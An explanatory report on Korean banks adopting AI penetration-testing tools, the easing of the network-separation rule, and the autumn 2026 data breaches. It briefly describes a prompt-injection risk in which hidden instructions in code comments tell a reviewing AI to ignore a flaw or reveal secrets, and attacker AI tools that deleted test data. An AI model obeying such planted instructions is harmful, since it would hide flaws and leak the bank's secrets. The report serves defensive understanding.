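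| Woori group | Xint Web, from Theori, for finding flaws in web applications | In use since May; continuous checks announced in August | Woori, in Lee; Theori, in 방 |
| Shinhan Bank | Generative AI for penetration tests, detection and response; model not named | In use since June | Shinhan, in Lee |
| Shinhan group | In-house AI diagnostic tools for finding flaws | Being introduced in May | Shinhan, in Digital Today |
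| Hana group | Hana AI Security Framework, for the whole security process | In development, with a phased rollout | Hana, in Lee |
| KB Kookmin | AI-based security inspection system | Being built; still unfinished in late August | KB Kookmin, in Lee; industry sources, in 류 (August) |
| KB group | AI agents for simulated attacks and 24-hour monitoring | In use by May | KB, in Digital Today |
| NH NongHyup | No AI agents in penetration tests | None by August | FSS figures, in 박 and 서 |
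| Internet-only banks | AI agents in four penetration tests; tools not named | In use by August | FSS figures, in 박 and 서 |

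## How do AI penetration-testing tools work, and how good are they?

Woori's Xint Web sends AI agents to attack web applications while customers are using them. Theori describes the tool's stages in Xint's *Continuous Pentesting, Powered by AI* and its safety limits in *How to Safely Implement Autonomous AI Agents for Pentesting Live Apps* (2026). Both pages are marketing, so they are more reliable about how the tool works than about its effectiveness.

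### From a web address to a repair

A bank might, for example, use Xint Web to test a page where loan agents look up their own applicants. Before the test, the bank's staff specify which addresses the tool may visit, which pages it must avoid and which test account it can use. Xint Web first checks that the login works, since repeated failures could lock the account. It then explores the application as an ordinary user would and maps the pages and how they connect.

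The model uses the map to work out where the application might go wrong. According to Xint, the tool generates 30 to 50 attack scenarios for each web address. One scenario for the lookup page might be that the page checks whether the user has logged in, but not whether the applicant belongs to that agent.

The tool then has to test the suspected flaw without doing damage. The bank could set up two test agents with invented applicants, and the tool would log in as one agent and try to open the other's record. Success would prove the flaw without exposing a real customer. Because an AI model can mistake an ordinary response for a success, a separate verifier repeats each attack before the tool reports it. Xint gives the example of changing a suspicious request slightly, resending it and checking that the result is consistent.

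Flaws can be more serious in combination. Suppose another page reveals applicants' reference numbers, which might look harmless on its own. Together with the faulty lookup page, it would let an intruder copy every applicant's record. Testers call a sequence of flaws like this an attack path. To find one, the tool has to retain information from one page while it works on another.

The final report gives each flaw a severity rating, steps to reproduce it and a suggested repair. In this example, the repair is to make the server check which agent is responsible for an applicant before it returns the record. The bank's programmers make the change, and the tool can then repeat the test to see whether the repair worked.

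### Scanners and source-code review

A conventional scanner looks for known flaws and remains a cheap, sensible way to find outdated copies of well-known programs. It would probably miss the faulty lookup page, because that flaw exists only in one bank's own software and the page seems to work normally. A Woori official told Lee that Xint goes beyond known flaws and identifies complex attack paths that people would struggle to detect.

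Xint Web tests from outside, without the source code, an approach specialists call black-box testing. Theori's Xint Code reads the source code instead. SANS, a security training organisation, describes a similar process in which the AI first summarises every function and workflow in the program.

Large programs contain more code than a model can usefully process at once, so these tools have to narrow the search. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps only the code an outsider's input could reach, which cuts the amount to analyse by up to 97 per cent. A model then simulates an attacker with limited access to check whether each suspected flaw is exploitable.

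A bank has good reason to both review an application's code and test the application while it is running. A code review can reveal flaws on pages that an outside tester never reaches, and testing can reveal setup mistakes that may not appear in the code.

### Woori's speed claim

Woori used Xint to cut an assessment from two weeks to less than 12 hours, which is about 28 times faster in elapsed time. If the old assessment took human testers ten eight-hour days, or 80 working hours, Xint was about seven times faster than they were.

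The claim is plausible, since most penetration tests last one to two weeks (Lin, Jones et al., 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*). But Woori did not tell Lee whether the two assessments covered the same applications, or whether the 12 hours included time for staff to check the findings. Help Net Security's *Theori brings Xint Code to market for large-scale AI code security analysis* (2026) also gives 12 hours as the time Xint Code needs to analyse millions of lines of code, so Woori's figure may be partly based on the supplier's specifications.

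Theori's safety settings also limit how much Xint Web can test in 12 hours. In safe mode, it sends about two requests a second, or about 86,400 in 12 hours. At 40 scenarios per web address, and assuming ten requests per scenario, that is enough to test about 216 addresses. A large financial group could have many more, so a 12-hour test probably covers one application or a few, unless the tool runs several scans at once.

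### How often to test, and how fast to repair

A shorter test is useful mainly because a bank can repeat it more often. Suppose a bank tests every *T* days, each test takes *D* days, and the repair takes another *R* days. If a programmer introduces a flaw at a random moment and the next test finds it, the flaw stays open for an average of *T*/2 + *D* + *R* days. The table applies this formula to invented schedules.

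| Time between tests | Length of test | Time to repair | Average time the flaw stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 days | 30 days | 227 days |
| 1 year | 12 hours | 30 days | 213 days |
| 1 week | 12 hours | 30 days | 34 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 30 days | 31 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 2 days | 3 days |

A faster test saves only two weeks if the bank still runs it once a year. Running it weekly saves almost six more months. Going from weekly to daily tests saves only three more days, while cutting the repair time from 30 days to two saves 28.

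The FSS figures from 박 and 서 imply that each of the seven commercial banks ran a penetration test about every five or six weeks in 2026. But a bank has many applications and one test may cover only a few, so a minor page could go untested for much longer.

The formula assumes that the next test finds the flaw. If each test instead finds it with independent probability *p*, the average wait grows by *T*(1/*p* − 1) days. When *p* is 50 per cent, this adds a year for annual tests but a week for weekly ones. Frequent testing can therefore make up for some of a tool's misses, though not for flaws it will never find.

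Repair is often the slow part. In May, Anthropic reported that open-source developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had disclosed to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Many of the reports were recent, and volunteers maintain much of this software, so a bank may fix its own code faster. But in April, Theori described finding, assessing and fixing a critical flaw in CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language, with less than 45 minutes of human work.

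A bank that relies on someone else's software has to wait for a patch and then install it everywhere. In November, Xint described how it had found and disclosed a critical flaw in nginx, a widely used web server program. Every organisation with affected servers had to patch them itself.

### The first Korean results

On 3 September the FSC released interim findings from the first ten firms it had allowed to try frontier AI for security. The AI had analysed several million to tens of millions of lines of source code within hours, according to Financial News' *Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026). 도 (2026), in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*, reported that the AI also found flaws quickly and consistently, regardless of the skill of the staff using it. This could matter a good deal to regional banks, which have fewer specialists.

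The FSC thought the flaws were unlikely to cause immediate incidents because the firms had other protections, such as intrusion-blocking systems. It still told firms to apply patches promptly and keep track of the systems they expose to the internet.

These findings are good evidence of speed but weak evidence of quality, because the FSC did not announce how many flaws the firms had found, how many reports were false alarms or how many of the flaws human testers had missed. It planned to share more detail with the industry after the first round ended. The findings are also about reading source code, so they are little help in judging black-box tools such as Xint Web.

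### AI agents against professional testers

Lin and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, compared how well AI agents and people found flaws in a live university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each to search the network, then tried six existing agent set-ups and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model hands out tasks to other agents, and a separate component checks what they find. The researchers scored the findings for seriousness and technical difficulty, counting only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work to match the time the professionals had.

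| Tester | Findings | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals and cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The version that cost $18 an hour beat only five.

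Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, finished in under 20 minutes but outscored only two professionals. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS used the same GPT-5 model and did much better. This supports the argument in *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System* (Martin, 2026), a Theori white paper, that the software around a model matters as well as the model. Theori sells such software, Xint, but Lin and colleagues had no stake in it.

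ARTEMIS was good at pursuing many leads at once, with up to eight agents working in parallel, whereas one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers refused to open its page. But it struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web interface, and ARTEMIS found it only when the researchers gave it hints.

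The study was small, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore shows that AI agents can find flaws in a real network, but not that they could do so unnoticed at a well-guarded bank. The models it used date from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger.

### Theori's competition record

Theori's results come mostly from source-code analysis. From 2023 to 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, and Theori's system, RoboDuck, came third, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

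The systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs containing 63 vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written for the contest. RoboDuck's AI agents listed possible flaws and filtered out the weak candidates. They then tried to produce an input that triggered each remaining flaw, and wrote a repair. A working repair earned up to six points, and proof of a flaw earned up to two. Systems lost points for inaccurate submissions, so a team could not win by reporting every suspected flaw.

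That December, Xint Code found critical flaws in three widely used database programs at the ZeroDay Cloud hacking competition. *Announcing Xint Code* (Leano, 2025) reports that it beat every human team in the database category. Theori said that DARPA has since chosen Xint for research on autonomous application security (방, 2026, *티오리 모의해킹 '진트', 미 DARPA ‘애플리케이션 보안 연구' 수행*).

This is a strong record for a company building automated security tools. It is only indirect evidence of how well Woori's product, Xint Web, works, because Xint Web has to find flaws in a running website without seeing the code.

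### False alarms

False alarms take up time that staff could spend fixing real flaws. Xint claims that fewer than 25 per cent of its findings are false, compared with 75 per cent or more for traditional tools. These are the supplier's own figures.

The figure is plausible. In the university study, 18 per cent of findings from the better version of ARTEMIS were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals reported no invalid findings. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A smaller share of Mythos Preview's findings in source code were false. Outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious, and Anthropic reported that 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

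*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, May 2026) tested AI agents in a way closer to how Woori uses Xint Web. The agents received only the web addresses of three practice applications, one of them a mock bank. The applications had 108 known flaws between them, and no set-up found them all in a single run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did best overall, and 81 per cent of its reports were correct.

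The researchers, most of whom work for the security-testing firm Ethiack, ran each set-up three times. A tool called Strix, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found nearly twice as many flaws in the three runs combined as in an average run, and its reports were still fairly accurate. With the same model, a tool called PentAGI accumulated so many false alarms that repeated runs made its overall results worse. Continuous testing at Woori will therefore be worthwhile only if Xint's false alarms stay rare over many runs.

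### Flaws in business logic

A business-logic flaw lets a user break an application's rules through steps that each look normal. In an example on Theori's website, a customer transfers a negative amount of money and their own balance goes up. The faulty loan-agent page is another example. These flaws are a serious concern for banks, whose applications consist largely of rules about who may see or do what.

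Theori told 방 in August that Xint Web can find complex business-logic flaws in financial services. Other AI agents have struggled with this. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, collected 132 such flaws from real open-source software and removed the names and other details that would let a model recognise the program. They gave six agents 20 minutes and $5 for each attempt. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23 per cent of its attempts. All six agents missed 69 of the flaws in every attempt.

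A larger budget helped little, producing a success in only 8 of 160 attempts at difficult flaws. Restoring the identifying details of 20 programs helped much more, raising the success rate from 21 to 41 per cent. This suggests that models do better on software they have read about, and so would be less useful to a bank testing software it wrote itself.

Yang and colleagues did not test Xint, so their results do not refute Theori's claim. They also could not measure one of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, because all 20 of its attempts were blocked, probably by OpenAI's safeguards. Stronger models may well do better, but for now a clean report from an AI tester is poor evidence that a bank's application has no flaws of this kind.

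### Harm to live systems

A test on a live banking site can slow it down or damage its data. In October, Theori published a white paper on two AI tools that attackers can use, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, which 방 reported for ZDNet Korea. Investigators found traces of ARTEX in the autumn attacks. During a simple check with ARTEX, test data disappeared even though an AI-based safeguard was on. A scanner launched by CyberStrikeAI sent about 32,000 requests in 20 minutes, or 27 a second, which could disrupt the website under test.

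Theori was in effect testing rivals to its own product, Xint, but any tool that acts without human approval carries these dangers. Xint limits them by blocking database commands that change or delete data, and by slowing down when the server returns many errors. Staff can also stop a scan with one button. Theori reports more than 55,000 hours of testing on over 2,500 web domains without disruption.

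These precautions make the tests less thorough. Xint Web lets a bank exclude sensitive areas such as payment and administrator pages, where a flaw could do the most harm. A tool that isn't allowed to change data will also probably struggle to prove that a transfer page accepts a negative amount. A bank can avoid these limits by running the riskier tests on a separate copy of the application, which Xint Web supports, but the copy must closely match the live system.

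### Data sent to outside models

AI testing tools often send data to a model on another company's computers. That data might include source code, pages behind a login or details of flaws the bank has not yet fixed. Public bodies and some private companies in Korea restrict their use of foreign AI because they worry about sensitive security data leaving the country, according to 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*.

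Xint stores customers' source code only during an analysis and, as a backstop, automatically deletes it after two days. Its contracts with model providers forbid them to keep the data. These measures reduce the risk of a later leak, but the provider still processes the data, and the bank has to trust both companies to keep their promises.

The code can also mislead the AI that reads it. Google Cloud warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a program's comments or in a component from another supplier, telling the AI to ignore a flaw or reveal secrets. It advises security teams to treat their own code as untrusted.

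### The same method in an attacker's hands

Attackers can use the same loop of mapping, guessing and testing. Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS as open-source software. They argued that the release added little risk because similar tools already existed, and that defenders needed affordable ones.

An attacker can also tolerate a less reliable tool than a bank can. False alarms do an attacker little harm, one real flaw may be enough, and the attacker doesn't need to protect the bank's data. The bank has to find and repair flaws across all its applications.

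In return, the bank can give its tools test accounts and source code, and it can test an application before customers use it. In the study by Yang and colleagues, source code raised the agents' average success rate from 11 to 18 per cent, an advantage that a bank gives up if it relies on black-box testing alone.

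## Why did Korean rules restrict AI security tools, and how were they relaxed?

Before June 2026, a network separation rule dating from 2013 was a legal obstacle for Korean banks that wanted a commercial AI model to read their source code. The rule required a bank to keep its computer room apart from the internet, but the model ran on its developer's computers. The FSC relaxed the rule in stages, first for office software and then for AI used in security.

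### The attack of March 2013

At about 2 pm on 20 March 2013, computer networks failed at several Korean banks, including Nonghyup, Shinhan and Cheju. Three broadcasters, KBS, MBC and YTN, were also attacked that day. According to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Response to Cyberattack on Bank Servers* (2013), the banks were running again by 11 the next morning, except for some Nonghyup branches, and nobody had reported a leak of customers' personal data. South Korea later blamed North Korea for the attacks.

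*금융권 망분리 현황과 망분리 정책 개선에 대한 고찰* (Park, Jung and Lee, 2016) explains that the attackers disguised malware as a software patch. The banks' own patch management servers, which install updates on staff computers, then sent it to work PCs, where it deleted data.

In July 2013 the government ordered financial firms to separate their networks. Public bodies had been doing this since 2006, and a 2012 decree had extended it to large online businesses. Financial firms had until the end of 2014 to separate their data centres physically. Banks had until the end of 2015 for their head offices and branches, and other financial institutions had until the end of 2016.

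The new rules also covered the weakness the attackers had used. Firms had to minimize automatic file distribution on their internal networks and check that nobody had tampered with a file before sending it out.

### What the rule forbids

The rule has two main parts, both in Article 15 of the regulation on electronic finance. *Rationalization of Network Segregation for Continuity of Financial Services Following COVID-19* (Choi and Kwak, 2021) includes both in English.

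One part of the rules requires firms to cut off ordinary office systems on the internal network from the internet. They can do this "logically", by dividing one PC into a work environment and an internet environment.

The other part is stricter. Firms must *physically* separate the systems in their computer rooms from the internet, along with any terminal that connects directly to those systems for operation, development or security. An employee who needs both networks therefore uses two PCs. Because the rule covers security work, it applies to the staff who would use AI to look for flaws or intruders on a bank's servers.

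Network separation was never total, because a banking app needs some path from the internet to the account system to show a balance. In 2015 the authorities set out exceptions for servers that had to exchange data with a particular outside organisation, or in real time with the bank's internet-facing servers. A firm using an exception could open only the channels it needed, and had to assess the risk itself and put substitute controls in place.

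### What separation stops

The rule works best against malware that arrives through an employee. If a loan officer opens an infected attachment on an ordinary network, the attacker could take over that PC and use it to reach the servers. With physically separated networks, the attachment opens on an internet PC that has no connection to the work network. Malware that reaches a work PC some other way, such as on a USB stick, can't directly receive instructions from the attacker or send data back. Park, Jung and Lee add that firewalls and antivirus software were of limited use against sophisticated attacks of this kind.

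Their list of seven major security incidents at Korean financial firms between 2011 and January 2014 also indicates that network separation does little against someone who already has access. In four of the seven, an employee or outside contractor leaked the customer data.

Some firms also applied the rule badly. Staff could use USB sticks to copy files from the protected half of a logically separated PC. Some companies let any file pass between the two networks, however sensitive, or had no approval procedure for important ones.

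Network separation also leaves a gap at internet-facing systems, because customers and business partners have to reach them. An outside contractor's computer could be exempt from separation if it connected only to systems in a buffer zone kept apart from the internal network. The rule therefore protected a bank's core network much more strongly than the internet-facing systems around it.

### Why it blocked AI and cloud software

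SaaS is software that runs on the supplier's computers and is used over the internet, so it must constantly exchange data with the customer's computers. This exchange conflicts with physical network separation, according to *금융회사 SaaS 이용 관련 망분리 규제 개선의 주요 내용과 시사점* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim. Most generative AI services work the same way as SaaS.

Many modern security products also need an internet connection. Typically, a small program on each of the bank's machines records what the machine is doing and sends the record to the supplier, whose software looks for signs of an attack. A bank could run an open-weight AI model on its own hardware without a connection, but such models still lagged behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks.

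Choi and Kwak described in 2021 how the rule harmed security. It made development, operations and security staff less productive, and it prevented the use of zero trust, which removes the fixed boundary between inside and outside the network that the rule assumed.

The Financial Services Commission (FSC) first made exceptions through its regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets approved firms try services the rules would otherwise forbid. Between September 2023 and January 2026, 32 firms received permission to use 85 SaaS programs, according to the FSC's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026). The roadmap in *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) had opened the sandbox to generative AI and to SaaS for information security. Banks could therefore connect AI security tools to their protected systems before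 2026, but only with special approval.

On 20 April 2026 the FSC made part of this permanent, letting firms use SaaS for office work without going through the sandbox (Financial Services Commission, *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service*, 2026). The FSI had to screen each program first, and firms had to review their security measures every six months. The exemption did not cover customers' identification numbers or personal credit information.

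The change also applied only to the clause on office terminals and did not cover the computer room, according to the law firm Kim & Chang's *금융회사 및 전자금융업자 내부 업무망 SaaS 활용시 망분리 예외 적용*. A bank's personnel department could therefore use cloud software without special permission, while the staff guarding its servers still needed permission.

### The exception for security

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before the April change. On 22 May the FSC's vice chairman, Kwon Dae-young, met security chiefs and set out a separate exception for AI and SaaS used in security.

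The Financial Services Commission (FSC) planned to select firms in three rounds, screening about ten in June or July, another 10 to 20 in August or September, and the rest in the last quarter of the year. Among firms that did not apply, the FSI would check up to 17 for flaws that AI could find. The FSC also planned to reduce or waive penalties for minor system failures caused by patching flaws promptly, provided the firm restored service quickly and protected its customers. This removed one reason to delay a repair, since a patch can itself bring a banking system down.

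The FSS gave permission through a no-action letter, a regulator's written promise not to penalise a named firm for breaking a rule in a specified way. The network separation rule itself stayed in force. The FSS reasoned that the rule exists to protect financial systems from cyber threats, so an exception that helped firms defend themselves against AI served the same purpose.

The letter waived two provisions for one year from the date of a firm's selection: the physical separation of the computer room, and the procedures for using cloud services. A firm could connect its computer-room systems, and the terminals its security staff used to reach them, directly to outside AI. The letter gave GPT, Claude and Gemini as examples, along with security products such as Falcon, SentinelOne and Splunk. The waiver covered only the uses described in the firm's application, and the firm had to meet a long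 list of conditions. Among other things, it had to:

- choose services with at least one recognised cloud security certificate, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27017
- use a paid business version of any generative AI service, under a contract that forbids the supplier to train models on the firm's data
- control all other connections to the internet, outside programs and third-party apps
- encrypt or otherwise protect the connection to the AI service
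- give each user only the access they need, and require more than a password to log in
- monitor and control any entry or transfer of personal credit information
- keep records of use and unusual behaviour for at least a year

These conditions aim to allow only a narrow, monitored exception to the isolation of the computer room. They cover connections, access and data, but none directly limits how far an AI agent may act without a person's approval. Guidelines from the Financial Services Commission (FSC) that took effect on 22 June did address that point, but they were voluntary. Under them, AI should for now assist people and work under human supervision, according to the FSC's *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026).

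The FSS could withdraw its promise if a firm had given false information, done something other than what it had applied to do, or failed to meet the conditions. It could also withdraw it if the law or the underlying facts changed.

Each firm also had to report to the government on how the threats from advanced AI differed from older ones, what damage an attacker could do with such models, and which defences worked. The FSC planned to use these findings in guidelines for the whole sector, including firms left out of the tests.

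### Who was eligible and who got in

To qualify for the first round, a firm needed at least 10 trillion won in assets (about $7 billion), at least 1,000 permanent employees and a dedicated chief information security officer. Forty-nine firms met these requirements. Park Min-kyu, a member of the National Assembly, later told a parliamentary audit that only 20 had applied, as 도 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*.

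The regulators chose the ten firms that 김 listed: the banks Shinhan, Hana, Woori and KakaoBank, three securities firms, two insurers and a card company. KB Kookmin and NH NongHyup were not among them, and it is unclear whether either bank had applied.

On 3 September the Financial Services Commission lowered the bar for the second round.

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum assets | 10 trillion won | 2 trillion won |
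| Minimum permanent staff | 1,000 | 300 |
| Eligible financial firms | 49 | 59 |
| Eligible electronic payment firms | None | 16 |
| All eligible firms | 49 | 75 |
| Places | 10 | Up to 15 |

Under a separate test, each payment firm needed at least 2 trillion won in electronic transactions a year and more than 10 per cent of its revenue from electronic financial services. The FSC admitted them because they handle large sums and are highly exposed to hacking, 도 reported. Their trade association had been lobbying for their inclusion since at least June, according to *핀테크 대상 AI 보안 목적 망분리 가이드라인 12월 나온다* (손, 2026).

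The second round offered roughly as many places per eligible firm as the first. The first had ten places for 49 firms, or one for every 4.9, and the second had 15 for 75, or one for every five. If the 75 include the ten firms that already had letters, as seems likely, the second round had one place for every 4.3 remaining firms. If all 15 places were filled, only 25 firms would have permission after two rounds.

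Cutting the asset requirement by 80 per cent and the staff requirement by 70 per cent added only ten more financial firms to the pool of candidates, most of them payment companies. The lower staff requirement allowed K bank and Toss Bank to apply for the first time. KB Kookmin, NH NongHyup and other large firms that had missed out could try again (임, 2026, *금융권 망분리 테스트 신청 문턱 낮췄지만 또 '대형사 우위'*).

Applications for the second round closed on 14 September, and the FSC was due to consider the selection on 7 October. No second-round firm could therefore have had a letter when the first of the autumn breaches came to light on 30 September. 서 (2026) reported in *'망분리 예외' 국민은행 탈락...농협·기업은행 선정* that NH NongHyup got a place in November and KB Kookmin missed out again.

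### Plans to lift the rule completely

The letters covered only security. From the start, the FSC also intended to exempt the most capable firms from network separation entirely, again through the sandbox. Those firms could then also use outside AI in customer service, asset management and credit decisions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Firms to Use Generative AI on Internal Networks*.

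On 10 June, the chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC) told the heads of the five big financial groups to prepare for this with specific plans for using AI in their businesses. He also urged them to join the security tests, according to the FSC's *FSC Chairman Holds Meeting with Financial Holding Companies* (2026). A month later, he promised that he would "soon" finalise and announce a plan to lift the restrictions completely, Financial News reported.

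Lifting the rule for some firms would still leave limits on how they could use AI. Banks may use personal credit information only for purposes that the customer agreed to in advance, and a new service needs new consent. 이 (2026), in *AI은행 첫 관문 '망분리' 풀렸지만… 정보활용 장벽 등 여전*, reported on 27 July that the industry saw this as the next obstacle. The consent requirement matters far more for personalised banking services than for security tools, which can do much of their work on source code and system records.

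By early September, officials were still discussing the promised plan. Yoo Young-jun, the FSC's director general of digital financial policy, said they were working with other agencies on ways to lift the rule in full, starting with the strongest firms, according to Financial News. In May the FSC had said it would screen the remaining firms in a third round of security tests in the last quarter, but it now said it would set the timing and the number of places after seeing how the first two rounds went.

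### Is one year long enough?

Park Min-kyu blamed the letters' terms for the low number of applications. Each letter lasted one year and had no provision for extension, so a firm might spend heavily on an AI security system and then have to disconnect it.

The one-year limit probably favoured one-off searches for flaws over the continuous detection of intruders. A bank can have an AI model read its source code within weeks, then keep the list of flaws and cancel the subscription. A monitoring system protects the bank only while it is running, and the bank must first install it across its machines, connect it to its other defences and train staff to use it. Banks bear the cost of the security conditions, such as access controls and record-keeping, with either kind of tool.

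The term may not be the only reason 29 eligible firms stayed out of the first round. The FSC had announced that it would take only about ten firms at first and that two more rounds would follow, so some may have decided to let others go first. In September the FSC said it might offer further temporary permissions or make the change permanent if demand was high enough. That gave firms some reason to expect they could keep their systems, but not enough certainty to budget for them.

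### Did the selection favour large firms?

Large firms still had an advantage after the FSC lowered the entry requirements, because assessors judged applicants on their security and their ability to use AI. An FSS official acknowledged to 임 that large firms might do better because they had already used AI more. Someone in the financial industry argued that capable firms could be left out, and that the regulators should accept as many qualified firms as possible.

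The FSC had said in May that it would start with the most capable firms, because security and AI skills varied widely, and extend the exception as others caught up. A firm that connects its servers to an outside service and then fails to monitor the connection may end up less secure than before. Many small firms would struggle to do that monitoring. Savings banks, for example, average about six security staff each, according to Park Min-kyu.

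The drawback is that the firms with the fewest specialists have to wait longest, though they might gain the most from an AI tool. The FSC's early findings made this harder to justify, since the AI had found flaws consistently whatever the user's skill. But the findings covered only the search for flaws, and a small firm would still have to secure the connection and fix what the AI found. The FSC's answer for such firms was a support centre offering advice and AI-based vulnerability checks. This gives them some of the benefit without a permanent opening in their networks, though occasional checks do not replace continuous monitoring.

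### The reasons for caution

Security specialists disagreed about how quickly to relax the network separation rule, as The Asia Business Daily's *"Defending AI with AI"...Government Loosens Network Separation for Security AI* reported. An official at a large commercial bank told the newspaper in May that relaxing the rule was essential for studying AI-based attacks before criminals used them. A security expert at another commercial bank preferred gradual easing, with the authorities reviewing each case. Others warned that connecting to outside AI would give attackers new ways in. Yeom Heung-yeol, a professor of information security at Soonchunhyang University, wanted controls matched to the level of risk and several layers of defence, including zero trust.

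The warning about new ways in has a precedent in the 2013 attack that led to the rule. The intruders reached so many computers because the banks' machines accepted whatever their update servers sent. A cloud security product can create a similar risk, because its program runs on every machine and takes instructions from the supplier. An attacker who compromised the supplier, or stole a bank administrator's login, might be able to use the product in the same way. The conditions in the no-action letter reduce the risk from a stolen login by requiring stronger authentication and limited access. To guard against a compromised supplier, a bank has to rely mostly on its own monitoring and the supplier's certificate.

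## What happened in the attacks that began in September 2026?

On the afternoon of 30 September 2026, Shinhan Bank told the FSS that some of its customers' loan data had leaked, and the FSS began an on-site investigation, according to 이종용 (2026) in *신한은행, 주민번호 등 고객정보 유출…금감원 현장조사*. Seven financial firms had reported leaks by 5 October, and 37 had by 3 November. The intruders took a lot of personal data but fairly little money, and none of the reported money thefts was from a bank.

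### The first week

Shinhan disclosed on 1 October that data on about 25,000 customers had leaked, mostly details they had given when applying for loans. *Shinhan Bank hit by data breach affecting 25,000 customers* (Lee, 2026) reported that the data included 66 resident registration numbers, which are Korea's national identity numbers. It also included 97 items of "connected information", codes that identify the same person across different companies' online services.

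Shinhan blocked the outside internet addresses involved and suspended the affected services. Customers could check on its website or mobile app whether their data had leaked, and the bank opened a call centre for reports about the breach. Its chief executive, Jung Sang-hyuk, apologised and said the bank would take full responsibility for any losses.

KB Kookmin and Hana announced smaller leaks the next day. Both banks told customers that the intruders had entered systems separate from internet and mobile banking and that no transaction data had leaked, and both promised to compensate any losses in full. BNK Financial Group, the parent of Busan Bank, said data on 11 outsourced workers had leaked. Woori and NH NongHyup said attackers had tried to get in but had exposed no information, according to *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

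| Bank | System entered | Size of leak | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | Lookup service for loan agents | 25,727 records | Names, phone numbers, incomes, loan limits, some resident registration numbers |
| KB Kookmin | Mobile system for employees | 119 customers | Names, phone numbers, addresses, encrypted resident registration numbers |
| Hana | Sales support system | 89 customers | Names, resident registration numbers, addresses, emails, phone numbers, workplaces |
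| Busan | Web page for a staff mobile sales system | 11 outsourced workers | Personal information |

The exact figure for Shinhan came later, on 19 October, in *이찬진 "은행권 해킹사고, CEO 책임 검토 사안"* (임, 2026). The figures for KB Kookmin and Hana had not changed by then.

Shinhan said it had detected its own breach, and KB Kookmin and Hana may have found theirs because of Shinhan's discovery. By 2 October the regulators had passed the attackers' internet addresses and methods to other agencies. A firm that knows an attacker's address can search its records for earlier visits, and the authorities later looked for more victims in this way. The dates above are therefore dates of disclosure, and the break-ins could have happened some time before.

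The other three of the first seven firms were Yegaram Savings Bank, Welcome Savings Bank and Hyundai Capital, a consumer lender. Park reported on 5 October that the seven leaks had affected more than 67,000 people, and a day later Smalley put the number at 68,000 or more. The four banks in the table account for about 26,000 of these. The leaks at the two savings banks and Hyundai Capital must therefore have affected roughly 41,000 people, or three in five, though these leaks received much less attention.

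### How the attackers got in

All four banks lost data from their supporting networks. At Shinhan, the intruder bypassed the identity check on the loan agents' lookup service, then repeatedly entered lookup values to collect customers' records, according to the Herald Economy's *대출모집인 전용 서비스 '보안 구멍'* (2026).

Early accounts of the Shinhan breach also mentioned credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries usernames and passwords stolen from one service on another. A bank can stop most such logins by asking for a second proof of identity, but this does little good if a faulty identity check can be skipped altogether. Investigators suspected that a server linked to the attack had been used for credential stuffing, so the attackers may have used both methods.

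Shinhan had checked for authentication bypass flaws like this one two years earlier, 조 (2026) reported in *약한 고리 노린 해킹에 속수무책 은행권*. That check may not have covered the loan agents' service, or the flaw may have appeared afterwards.

At the other three banks, the attackers entered through systems built for staff. *업무망 전수점검⋯은행권 인증·접근통제 '수술'* (이도훈, 2026) described how banks had concentrated their security on the systems customers use and were now extending it to the surrounding systems.

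Park Se-jun, the chief executive of Theori, argued that it was rational for the attackers to target systems with fewer users. A banking app has tens of millions of users and several layers of checks behind its login, while the systems the attackers entered served a few hundred or a few thousand people and received less attention. Some hold little sensitive data but can be a way into the internal network, he wrote in comments reported in *해킹 비상 한국, 이제 시작* (방, 2026). Park sells testing for such systems, but the regulators' findings are consistent with his argument.

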